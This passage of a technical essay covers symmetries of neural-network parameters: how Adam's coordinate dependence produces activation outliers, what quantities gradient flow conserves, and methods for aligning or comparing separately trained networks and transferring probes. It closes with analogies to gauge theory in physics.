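| Adam | single | softmax-1 | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as long | single | softmax-1 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as long | single | softmax-1 | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | single | softmax-1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | softmax-1 | 380.9 | 26.7 |
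| OrthoAdam | single | ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |

The comparison between Adam and OrthoAdam with a single gain is the clearest evidence that Adam makes particular coordinates meaningful. Both optimizers divide by a running average of squared gradients and reach nearly the same perplexity, but only Adam divides along the stored axes.

However, Adam is not the only possible cause, because outliers return under OrthoAdam when each coordinate has its own gain. Elhage and colleagues showed that outliers can appear under Adam without individual gains, but this doesn't rule out the gains as another cause. The last row of the table is harder to explain. If the initial weights, the architecture and the optimiser's random basis all favoured no direction, nothing would make outliers lie along the standard axes, so some other part of this set-up probably still depended on those axes.

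*S2D* (2026) concludes from such results that the extreme size of outliers is mostly an artefact of optimisation. Even if transformers in general don't need such large outliers, a particular trained model may still rely on its outlier coordinates, so setting them to zero could damage it.

The standard axes can also help Adam. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that Adam trained GPT-2 significantly worse when an orthogonal transformation mixed all 125 million parameters. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) also found that rotations across larger parts of a transformer do more harm, while rotating the weights of each output unit separately preserved performance. The harmful rotations go far beyond the symmetries of the residual stream, which leave the hidden units intact. This may be why Elhage and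 colleagues could rotate the stream during training without hurting performance.

### Optimisers that respect rotations

Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M, writes M as a product UΣVᵀ of two orthogonal parts and a diagonal matrix of singular values, and moves the weights in proportion to UVᵀ, which is M with all its nonzero singular values set to 1. Rotating M on either side rotates U or V in the same way, so the step rotates in the same way too.

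Suppose a model depends on two matrices U and V only through UVᵀ. Rotating both by Q leaves the loss unchanged and turns the gradient G into GQ. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that an update rule using only the current gradient gives correspondingly rotated steps for every Q if and only if its step has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where the matrix H depends only on GGᵀ, which the rotation does not change. Gradient descent has this form with a constant H, and so does Muon without momentum, with H = (GGᵀ)^(−1/2), when the inverse exists. Adam's steps change correspondingly when coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped, but not under general rotations.

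Singh then tested optimisers on twins, pairs of networks that initially compute the same function. In a small transformer that learned addition modulo 47, one twin had the query and key weights of each head rotated by the same random matrix. As a baseline, Singh measured how far a network drifted from a copy whose weights had been randomly changed by about the size of a rounding error. With SGD, the rotated twins stayed about as close as the baseline copies. With Muon, the twins eventually drifted apart, but so did the baseline copies, which suggests numerical instability. With Adam, the twins separated at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56 percent in relative Frobenius distance.

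The query–key product is invariant under rotations inside a head, so this difference between the trained twins does not come from the coordinates used to write their weights. The initial choice of coordinates changed what the heads learned. An invariant quantity of a trained network can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice made before training.

Even gradient descent preserves only some of an attention head's symmetries. Rotated versions of a head train equivalently, but differently scaled versions do not, as we saw with the gradient scores.

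Using Muon is not always enough to remove outliers from language models. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined Muon with a single gain in RMSNorm and an extra learned projection for the embeddings. They report an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model. A 1.4-billion-parameter model that used Muon without the other two changes had an excess kurtosis of 361.35, according to a list of test models released with their code. Kaul and colleagues also found outliers when they changed the optimiser but kept a gain for each coordinate.

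The choice of optimiser matters less in some fine-tuning experiments. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found lower activation kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and nearly equal on two. Fine-tuning may be too short to change axes that became special earlier in training.

Findings from models trained with Adam may not apply to newer models trained with Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) adds Kimi K2, which used a variant. But developers usually keep Adam for embeddings and biases, some of which write directly to the residual stream. Some variants of Muon also make training depend on the coordinate axes again. NorMuon, for example, normalises the rows of its update, and each row of a matrix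 that writes to the stream corresponds to one coordinate. In *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon* (2026), NorMuon had a lower validation loss than Muon for most of training at three model sizes. Researchers therefore need to measure outliers in each model instead of inferring them from the optimiser.

### What gradient flow conserves

Training can also leave a record in the relative sizes of weights. Consider a relu unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v. As long as w keeps its sign, the loss depends on the two weights only through their product p = wv. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to p, the derivatives with respect to w and v are vg and wg. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so

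dw/dt = −vg and dv/dt = −wg.

It follows that

d(w² − v²)/dt = 2w(−vg) − 2v(−wg) = 0.

The difference w² − v² stays the same throughout training. For a unit with several inputs and outputs, the conserved quantity is the sum of the squares of the incoming weights and bias minus the sum of the squares of the outgoing weights.

Suppose two units have weights (w, v) that start at (2, 3) and (20, 0.3), so both contribute 6x for positive x. Gradient flow then raises wv to 8 in both, and the weights end at about (2.43, 3.30) and (20.00, 0.40). Both units now contribute 8x, but w² − v² is still −5 for the first and 399.91 for the second. The starting weights determine this difference, and we can't learn it from the function.

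The record is exact only for gradient flow. A gradient-descent step of size η multiplies w² − v² by 1 − η²g², and continuous weight decay of strength λ shrinks it by a factor of e^(−2λt) over time t. Other optimisers conserve different quantities. For example, if each weight moves at the same speed according to the sign of its gradient, as roughly happens on Adam's first step, v − w stays constant while both weights are positive. Starting from (2, 3), this rule would reach a product of 8 at about (2.37, 3.37), so the final weights also contain evidence about the optimiser.

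A similar calculation for an attention head without RoPE shows that gradient flow conserves the matrix W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ. For a head of width 64, this matrix has 2,080 independent entries, but the head's query–key symmetries have 4,096 dimensions. The 2,016 dimensions without a matching conserved quantity are the rotations. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that independent conservation laws always give independent symmetries of the loss, but that the reverse is false. A symmetry gives directions in which the loss is flat, but it gives a conserved quantity only if those directions are also the gradient of a single function. Scaling directions can meet this condition, but rotations in their two-layer linear example do not.

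Changing w² − v² along an orbit does not change the network's function. This conserved quantity is mostly a coordinate for the flat directions of the loss, so there is little reason to expect it to explain what the network has learned. Conserved quantities in physics are often more informative about how a system behaves; a gas with more energy, for instance, behaves differently from the same gas with less.

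There are some objections to this view. Symmetries that depend on the data, such as those of dead or always-active units, can appear and disappear during training, so they may tell us more about what happened. But their conserved quantities would probably also just describe positions along flat directions. A better objection is that the balance of the weights affects later learning. Under gradient flow, the product changes at the rate

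dp/dt = −(w² + v²)g,

so for the same g, the unit (20, 0.3) changes about 31 times as fast as (2, 3). In a network with many units, such differences may determine which units fit the data first and which function training finds. One practitioner reports that choosing scales to minimise the total gradient norm made it possible to train networks of more than 100 layers without skip connections, although normalisation layers seem to have a similar benefit. The imbalance therefore matters for where training goes, even though it says nothing about what the network currently computes.

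### Breaking the symmetry on purpose

Rotational symmetries can give a conserved quantity if the optimiser has momentum. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) compare this quantity to angular momentum in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*. They study Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which imitates a frictionless particle whose mass grows as the loss falls. If the weights start to rotate along an orbit, some of the fixed energy goes into motion that doesn't change the network's function, leaving less for motion that reduces the loss.

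To prevent this, Silverstein and colleagues added a query bias b_Q and a value bias b_V to each head. They drew the entries of both biases at random for each batch rather than learning them, and the trained model uses their averages. A single fixed bias would still allow rotations around its own direction, so the biases must vary between batches to break the remaining symmetry.

They trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 500 million tokens. Breaking the symmetry lowered the best validation loss of two runs from 3.93 to 3.35 with ECD, from 3.84 to 3.67 with SGD and from 3.49 to 3.33 with SOAP, an adaptive optimiser that roughly respects rotations. With AdamW, a common version of Adam, the loss rose from 3.38 to 3.53. This fits their explanation, since AdamW had already broken the symmetry, but two runs per optimiser is little evidence. The benefit also depended on the hidden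 layers. ECD models with GELU units improved by only 0.03 on average, and their symmetric versions already reached a loss of 3.17.

If we ignore the usual scaling by head width, the query bias multiplies the unnormalised attention to a token with vector x by e^(b_Qᵀ W_K x). The model can therefore learn to draw a head's attention to certain tokens by aligning their keys with b_Q. In one head of the first layer, the most strongly aligned tokens included "Considering", "Given" and "Assuming", while the least aligned were word fragments such as "oll" and "rim". The mean alignment of the top tokens was 0.73, compared with 0.49 in symmetric models and a maximum of about 0.58 expected by chance. The average gain on logic puzzles was not statistically significant.

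However, the meaning of this direction does not depend on its coordinates, since rotating the keys and b_Q together leaves b_Qᵀ W_K x unchanged for every token. A learned query bias also provides such a direction, but it doesn't break the symmetry because it can rotate during training. The fixed bias keeps the same direction throughout training, and the model learns to use it.

### Separating training history from function

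We can test whether a statistic depends on coordinates by applying a random symmetry to the trained network and remeasuring the statistic. In Elhage and colleagues' rotation experiment, kurtosis fell from a high value to about 3 while the model's predictions hardly changed. A random choice of axes would almost never produce the high value, so it is evidence about training. It is not a property of the function, because a rotated model computes the same function without it.

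The random symmetry has to come from the correct group, so we must first move any per-coordinate gains into the next weights. Rotations have a natural uniform distribution, so we can compare the original kurtosis with its values in many equally likely rotated versions of the network. To test w² − v², we have to choose a range of scales because positive rescalings have no such distribution, and that choice affects how unusual the original value seems.

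Some special directions pass this test because they rotate with the network. Guda studies the residual stream relative to the unembedding vector of the token that the model predicts. This direction is covariant, and its angles to other directions in the stream do not depend on the axes. Guda finds that it lies about 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which the stream varies most. An angle near 90 degrees is not unusual in itself, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically differ from a right angle by only about 1 degree. Guda's intervention is more informative. After removing the predicted token's direction, Guda scrambled the highest-variance directions that remained, and the output changed after 1.17 tokens on average, compared with 22.86 for a random subspace. Part of this difference may come from the size of the disturbance, because high-variance directions carry more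 of the activation.

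## Comparing the internals of two networks

Researchers often train the same architecture twice from different random weights and ask whether both networks learned the same features. Comparing unit 37 of one network with unit 37 of the other can't answer this, because the order of the units depends on the random start. Matching units by position fails even for two versions of a single network. The two-unit network with weights (2, 3) and (−1, −1) outputs 6x for positive x and x for negative x, and swapping its units doesn't change this. But if we average the weights of the original and swapped versions, both units become (0.5, 1), and the averaged network outputs x for positive x and 0 for negative x.

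We can get around this problem in two ways. We can align the networks by looking for a symmetry that brings the coordinates of one as close as possible to those of the other. Or we can describe each network by relations among its own activations, such as the angles between them, and compare the relations.

Neither method is certain to find a match. If two networks lie on the same orbit, some symmetry aligns them perfectly, but separately trained networks don't lie on the same orbit because they don't compute exactly the same function. The symmetries only determine which changes of coordinates to try before we conclude that two networks differ. We have to test whether any of these changes aligns the networks well.

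### Fitting a rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes fitting finds the rotation or reflection that best aligns one set of vectors with another. We run both networks on the same inputs, record the residual-stream vectors at the same layer, and subtract each network's average vector, which gives a₁, …, aₙ for the first network and b₁, …, bₙ for the second. We then find the matrix R in O(d) that minimizes the sum of the squared distances ‖R bᵢ − aᵢ‖².

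Since R preserves lengths, expanding the squares leaves only one term that depends on R, the sum of aᵢᵀR bᵢ, which should be as large as possible. To maximise it:

1. Add up the matrices aᵢbᵢᵀ to get a d × d matrix C.
2. Write C as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal and contains the singular values.
3. Set R = UVᵀ.

This works because the sum of aᵢᵀR bᵢ equals the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by the corresponding diagonal entry of UᵀRV. Since UᵀRV is orthogonal, none of its entries exceeds 1, and R = UVᵀ makes all the diagonal entries equal to 1.

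For example, suppose two inputs have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) in the first network and (0, 2) and (−1, 0) in the second. (We skip the averages here.) C has rows (0, 4) and (−1, 0) and singular values 4 and 1. R has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). It turns (0, 2) into (2, 0) and (−1, 0) into (0, 1), so the fit is perfect.

A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, so a rotation fitted to only a few inputs can match them well by chance. Testing R on inputs not used to fit it avoids this problem.

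### Matching units

Hidden units can only be reordered, or for some nonlinearities rescaled, so R has to be a permutation. The sum to maximise now takes one entry of C from each row and column. If C has rows (9, 8) and (8, 1), matching the pair with the largest entry first gives 9 + 1 = 10, but the other matching gives 8 + 8 = 16. Finding the best matching is called the linear assignment problem, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it in time that grows as the cube of the number of units.

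With relu units, the choice of matching can depend on the units' scales. Multiplying the first unit of the second network by 10 changes the rows of C to (90, 8) and (80, 1), and the first matching now has the higher total, 91 to 88. Using correlations instead of inner products removes this dependence.

In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa matched units by their activations in this way and also by their weights. Weight matching means finding the reordering that makes the two networks' weights most similar. It requires no data, but it is harder because reordering one layer's units also reorders the columns of the next layer's weight matrix. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices, so they solve an assignment problem for one layer while keeping the others fixed, then move to another layer, and repeat until nothing changes. This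 usually takes seconds to a few minutes. A third method, which learns the reordering by gradient descent, gave the best results but required far more computation.

They judged a match by averaging the two networks' weights in different proportions and measuring the loss barrier, which is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the average loss of the two networks. Entezari and colleagues had conjectured in 2021 that, for most networks trained by SGD, a suitable reordering of the neurons removes the barrier.

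After matching, the barrier was zero for networks trained on handwritten digits and for wide ResNets (a common type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the barrier fell by 67 percent. For narrow networks it stayed well above zero. A remaining barrier doesn't prove that no good reordering exists, because a standard ResNet50 has about 10^55109 reorderings and a search can miss a good one.

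The same experiments show that the symmetry does not explain the success. Reorderings leave a network's function unchanged at every stage of training, but Ainsworth and colleagues could not remove the barrier at early stages. They also constructed two solutions to the same task that no reordering connects without a barrier. Training must therefore tend to produce solutions that can be aligned.

### Rotating attention heads

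Attention heads have symmetries besides reordering, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses a different class of symmetries for each kind of component.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, align each head by a rotation. Let W_Q and W_K belong to a head in one model, and W_Q′ and W_K′ to the same head in the other. They minimise

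‖R W_Q − W_Q′‖² + ‖R W_K − W_K′‖².

This is a Procrustes problem in which the columns of the weight matrices take the place of the activation vectors, so C is W_Q′W_Qᵀ + W_K′W_Kᵀ. A second rotation aligns the values and outputs in the same way. (Heads without rotary encoding allow any invertible matrix, so rotations use only part of their freedom.)

Zhang and colleagues then averaged the aligned models. They conclude that alignment consistently improves the result, but the gains are uneven:

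- For two image transformers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.60 to 10.22 percent. Guessing would give 10 percent. With the best of the other merging methods, alignment raised accuracy from 32.08 to 32.50 percent.
- For the language model RoBERTa, plain averaging gave almost the same scores with and without alignment.
- For the larger DeBERTa, alignment raised the score for recognising names in an unfamiliar dataset from 10.80 to 23.30, but left the score for classifying emotions at 2.99.

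The language models had all been fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Their coordinates probably still agreed closely, which would explain why RoBERTa gained so little.

### Transferring features between language models

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, asks whether a sparse autoencoder trained on one transformer works on another. The autoencoder's encoder computes feature coefficients from an activation vector, and its decoder reconstructs the vector from those coefficients.

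McCann used two models. The first was a transformer with 104,448 parameters, trained to check sequences of three kinds of brackets. Its five training runs shared fixed input and output weights. The second was Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, whose nine public runs did not share these weights. For each model, McCann applied the autoencoder from one run to the activations of another, first directly and then after a Procrustes rotation.

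Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average vector, and negative for anything worse.

| Comparison between runs | Bracket model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance without rotation | negative at all internal sites | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance with rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
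| Correlation of feature coefficients without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of feature coefficients with rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Average cosine between a feature direction and its best match | 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.93 |

The rotation also helped in the one comparison McCann made between an early and a late stage of a single Pythia run, raising explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73.

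But good reconstruction is weak evidence that two networks share individual features. In the bracket model, even random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations was reconstructed with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. The correlations in the table are a stricter test, because they measure whether a feature has large coefficients on the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia they rose a lot but remained well below 1, so a researcher who has worked out what a feature means in one run would have to check it again in the next.

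To show that separately trained networks learn the same features, researchers usually train an autoencoder on each network and compare the feature directions by cosine similarity. McCann argues that high similarity hides a mismatch, because it tests only the decoder, while the encoder reads from rotated coordinates.

This explanation is incomplete. If a random rotation separated the two networks, it would have rotated the feature directions too. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a direction among 4,096 unrelated ones has a cosine of about 0.15, not 0.9. McCann does not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many of their feature directions hardly moved during training. Repeating the comparison with different starting weights for each autoencoder would test this.

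McCann also claims that the rotations between Pythia runs are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. They have the expected distance from the identity, √(2·512) = 32, and their eigenvalues are spread evenly around the unit circle. However, shifting every coordinate one place, with the last becoming the first, also gives a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spaced eigenvalues. McCann did check that the rotations were not close to any permutation, but other structured rotations could pass all three checks. The fit has little data to determine R in directions where the activations hardly vary, so part of the apparent randomness may be noise.

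The bracket models show that networks can behave similarly and still be far from a common orbit. Their outputs were almost the same, but their weights still differed substantially after McCann searched over reorderings, rescalings and rotations. The effects of removing components correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between runs. The search may have missed a better alignment, in part because it allowed only rotations inside each head.

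McCann, the study's only author, used small models and notes that nobody has tested the result on models with 10 billion parameters or more. The paper doesn't describe testing the rotations on held-out text. McCann claims in the abstract that rotation also transfers steering vectors, but applied these vectors only without rotation in the experiments. On Pythia, each of the three vectors changed the outputs of the other runs more than the outputs of the run it came from.

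### Comparing relations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), compares networks without aligning them. For each network, we subtract the average activation vector and compute the Gram matrix of inner products between inputs. If K and L are the two Gram matrices, linear CKA is

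⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. In other words, it is the cosine between the two matrices, treated as long vectors. It lies between 0 and 1, and the networks can have different widths because both matrices have one row per input.

CKA and Procrustes fitting both depend on the singular values of C. CKA's numerator, ⟨K, L⟩, is the sum of their squares, while the best rotation's error depends on their sum. Squaring gives more weight to the directions in which both networks vary most, so CKA can be high even when the networks disagree in many weaker directions.

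CKA stays the same if we rotate either network's activations or multiply them all by the same number, but rescaling individual relu units can change it. Suppose two relu units have activations (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0) on four inputs. If we multiply the second unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network still computes the same function, but the CKA between the old and new activations is only 0.71. Duplicating and amplifying features, as Theiss and colleagues do, can change such similarities even more.

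A CKA value cannot be used to transfer anything from one network to another. Relative representations can, by describing each activation vector by its similarity to a fixed set of anchors. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, by Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), introduced this method. We choose K inputs as anchors, run them through each network, and replace every activation vector x by

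(cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_K)),

where a₁, …, a_K are the same network's vectors for the anchors. For example, x = (3, 4) with anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1) becomes (0.6, 0.8). After a quarter turn, the vector is (−4, 3), the anchors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the relative representation is still (0.6, 0.8).

A classifier trained on one network's relative representations can work on another's without further training if the two networks' relative representations are similar. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes such transfers between training runs and architectures, and between languages when the anchors have the same content in each language. The cosines would agree exactly if the networks differed only by a rotation. For separately trained networks, a successful transfer shows that the cosines agree closely enough for the task.

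Moschella and colleagues point out that other similarity functions would give different invariances. A later paper, *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026), uses whitened inner products, which stay the same under any invertible map if we whiten each network's activations separately.

A similarity measure can be invariant to too many transformations. If there are no more inputs than dimensions and the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent, some invertible linear map turns them into any other linearly independent set of the same size and dimension. A measure that is invariant to all invertible linear maps therefore cannot distinguish any two networks whose activations meet these conditions.

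The table shows what happens to each comparison when we change the coordinates of one network.

| Comparison | Reordering | Positive rescaling of units | Rotation | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match of units by inner products | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Best match of units by correlations | same | same | changes | changes |
| Error of the best Procrustes fit | same | changes | same | changes |
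| Linear CKA | same | changes | same | changes |
| Relative representation with cosines | same | changes | same | changes |
| Relative representation with whitened inner products | same | same | same | same |

### What equal outputs imply

Equal outputs guarantee an alignment at the last layer. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) considers two networks whose final hidden vectors h(x) and h′(x) have the same width d. Each network multiplies its vector by a readout matrix, Λ or Λ′, to get a score for every possible output. If the scores agree on every input x, then Λ′h′(x) = Λh(x).

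Suppose that both readout matrices have rank d and that the vectors h(x) span all d dimensions. We can then pick d outputs whose rows in Λ are linearly independent, and the matching rows of Λ′ are independent too. Calling these square blocks M and M′, we get M′h′(x) = M h(x), and therefore

h′(x) = M′⁻¹M h(x).

The same invertible matrix converts every hidden vector of one network into the corresponding vector of the other. This remains true even if the networks agree only on their softmax probabilities, as long as the differences between the readout rows also span all d dimensions. If the readout has biases, the hidden vectors can also differ by a constant vector.

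If both networks apply RMSNorm just before the readout and we move the gains into the readout matrix, all final vectors have length √d. An invertible map that preserves the length of enough different vectors must be a rotation or reflection, so Procrustes fitting would align the last layers perfectly.

Real networks meet the conditions only approximately. Lee and Kondor prove that if the average squared difference between the scores is at most ε², some linear map fits the hidden vectors with an average squared error of at most ε²/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the second readout matrix. With ε² = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the bound is 1, so close scores can guarantee little about the hidden vectors. The theorem does not apply if the networks agree only on the most likely output.

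The theorem does not apply to earlier layers, where networks with the same function can differ in ways that no linear map describes.

### Which probes to use, and what they transfer

If two networks have equal outputs, their final vectors can differ only by an invertible linear map and a constant shift. Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should allow for both. If one probe in the family reads a property in one coordinate system, another should give the same scores in any other coordinate system. They prove that if such a family is also a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree or contain only the zero function. Linear probes with a constant term are the degree 1 case.

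For example, with a single activation x, shifting x² by 1 gives x² − 2x + 1, which is still a polynomial of degree 2. But the functions you get by shifting relu(x) by 1, 2, 3 and so on are linearly independent, so no finite-dimensional family contains them all.

Quadratic probes can detect properties that linear probes miss. When a label depended on whether two hidden binary features were equal, a linear probe had 50 percent accuracy and a quadratic probe had 100 percent. But a quadratic probe restricted to 50 chosen terms failed after a change of coordinates, because a product of a few old coordinates generally involves many of the new ones.

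For transfers between networks, Lee and Kondor use a set of linear probes. They treat two activation vectors as equal if every probe gives them the same score, which produces a smaller space called the probe-visible quotient. They prove that if the probes in two networks can express exactly the same functions of the input, a unique linear map matches the two quotients, even if the networks have different widths. One has to test whether the probes of two real networks come close to meeting this condition.

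They trained 11 probes on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and transferred them to Mistral-7B, using unlabeled texts to align the two quotients. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. The control is a network with random weights.

| Property | Qwen-2.5-7B, original | Mistral-7B, transferred | Control |
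|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Most of the probes transferred well, but the one for jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) lost much of its accuracy.

Lee and Kondor also compared this method with a linear map between the full activation vectors. In a test with a different set of probes, they transferred a probe for privacy violations that was not in the set. On Mistral it reached 0.929 with the full map but only 0.677 through the quotient. They consider this drop an advantage because it indicates that the set of probes does not cover the property. They call it a "silent failure" when the full map transfers such a probe well to all the models tested. But these probes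 work on the new models, so their success is better read as evidence that the networks agree linearly on more than the chosen probes measure.

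## Methods from physics for continuous symmetries

Some rotations and rescalings change a network's coordinates but not its outputs. Physicists met a similar problem in the nineteenth century, because some physical theories contain quantities whose values can change without any physical effect. Physicists have several methods for dealing with such quantities.

### Redundancy in electrostatics

The electrostatic potential at a point, measured in volts, is the potential energy per unit of charge that a charged particle would have there. Forces depend only on how the potential varies from place to place, so adding 100 volts everywhere doesn't change the forces.

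James Clerk Maxwell illustrated this with an experiment by Michael Faraday, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025). If we charge the outside of a closed metal vessel, the potential of every body inside rises with the vessel's, but nothing happens to the bodies. Raising the vessel's temperature, by contrast, would burn them. We can detect the change in potential with a wire run from the earth through a hole in the vessel, because the wire's potential stays the same. Maxwell concluded that the potential was "a mere scientific concept" and not a physical state.

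As the wire example shows, a shift has no effect only if everything in contact with the system shifts too. Similarly, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weight by 10 changes the network's output unless we also divide its outgoing weight by 10.

Physicists call this kind of redundancy a gauge symmetry. The name comes from a 1918 theory by Hermann Weyl, in which the scale for measuring lengths could be chosen freely at every point in space and time. The theory failed as physics, but ReLU units have a similar freedom because the scale of each unit can be chosen separately.

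### Three ways to remove a redundancy

Suppose three bodies have potentials of 5, 7 and 10 volts. Adding the same number to all three changes nothing physical, so (105, 107, 110) describes the same situation. Gauge fixing picks one list by a rule, such as "the lowest potential is 0", which gives (0, 2, 5). Passing to the quotient treats all these lists as one and works only with what they share, such as the differences between the potentials. Dressing uses part of the system as a reference. For example, if we subtract the first body's potential from each of the others, any number added to all three cancels out, and we always get 2 and 5.

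| Method | Three bodies | Relu unit with weights (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge fixing | set the lowest potential to 0 | rescale until both weights have the same size, about (2.45, 2.45) |
| Quotient | keep only the differences | keep only the product 6 and the sign of the incoming weight |
| Dressing | measure potentials relative to the first body | use the size of the incoming weight as the unit of scale, which gives (1, 6) |

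Dressing and gauge fixing can produce the same numbers. Subtracting the first body's potential from every potential gives (0, 2, 5), and so does choosing the description in which that potential is 0. *Dressing vs. Fixing* (2024) warns that the dressing variable is therefore easy to mistake for a gauge transformation. A gauge transformation shifts every potential by a number we choose, whereas the dressing variable is the first body's potential, which shifts with the others. The dressed value 5 is the difference between two bodies' potentials, so it is the same in every description.

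Gauge fixing and the dressing field method are still closely related. *Gauge Fixing in QFT and the Dressing Field Method* (2024) constructs dressing variables from gauge-fixing conditions. For many common conditions, the dressing variable at one point depends on the fields at other points.

Passing to the quotient works only if the chosen invariants distinguish all the orbits. Oliver Heaviside and Heinrich Hertz removed the potentials from Maxwell's theory and kept only the electric and magnetic fields. In 1959, Aharonov and Bohm considered charged particles that pass on either side of a long coil. The fields outside the coil are zero whatever the current, but quantum mechanics predicts that the current shifts the particles' interference pattern. A number computed from the potential around a closed loop is also gauge-invariant, and it depends on the current if the loop encloses the coil.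 The in–out product of a relu unit similarly fails to distinguish some orbits, so the table adds the sign of the incoming weight.

### How far the analogy goes

Hashimoto, Hirono and Sannai (2024), in *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks*, treat the function of a network as the physical observable and its redundant parameters as gauge freedom. In a network of linear layers with weight matrices w₀, w₁, …, we can replace each w_n by

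G_{n+1}⁻¹ w_n G_n,

where G_n is an invertible matrix that we choose separately for each hidden layer. At the input and the output, G must be the identity, because the coordinates there have a fixed meaning. For example, three layers with the single weights 2, 3 and 5 multiply their input by 30. With G₁ = 2 and G₂ = 6 the weights become 1, 1 and 30, which have the same product.

Choosing G_n separately at each layer resembles the separate choice at each point in Weyl's theory. The resemblance is exact for linear networks whose state changes continuously with depth t. G(t) transforms their weights w into G⁻¹wG − G⁻¹(dG/dt), and potentials transform in the same way in the gauge theories that describe the nuclear forces. For relu layers, G_n can only be a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries, apart from reorderings of the neurons. The changes A and B of an attention head also fit the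 pattern, because we can choose them separately for each head.

The gauge description fits a rotation of the residual stream less well, because every layer must use the same rotation. Van Nierop treats this constraint as a gauge choice built into the architecture, where the matrix in each skip connection is set to the identity.

The analogy has other limits. When we remove the redundancy from electromagnetism, we still have fields that vary from place to place, but in a chain of invertible linear layers we have only the overall product, since we can set every layer but one to the identity, as in (1, 1, 30). Hashimoto and colleagues note that such a chain has only one dimension, its depth, so the gauge field has no physical content of its own.

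Another difference is that physical laws keep equivalent descriptions equivalent over time, while training can make two equivalent networks compute different functions, as the twins trained with Adam showed. François and Ravera, who apply the dressing method to transformers, say they don't claim that transformers have gauge symmetries in the field-theoretic sense.

The redundancy of attention also doesn't give the kind of equations that physicists derive from symmetries. Ferko, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory*, draw a network's weights at random and study averages over many draws, such as the average of f(x)f(y) for two inputs x and y. If the first-layer weights are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, rotating all inputs has the same effect as rotating these weights, which leaves their distribution unchanged. This symmetry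 constrains the outputs, because the average of f(x)f(y) can then depend only on the lengths of x and y and the angle between them.

For a small change of the weights, the general equation is

⟨δO⟩ = −⟨B·O⟩,

where O is any quantity computed from the outputs, δO is its change, and the angle brackets denote averages. If the change is a rotation of an attention head's queries and keys, B is the rate at which the log-probability of the weights changes. The left side is zero because the outputs stay the same. The right side is zero because O is constant on each orbit, and the changes in probability around a closed orbit add up to zero. The equation therefore reduces to 0 = 0, even if the distribution of the weights favours some directions. (The proof covers rotations. Orbits of more general invertible changes extend to infinity, so the distribution must also fall off fast enough.) Ferko and colleagues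 add that the redundancy may still matter for training.

### Gauge fixing in practice

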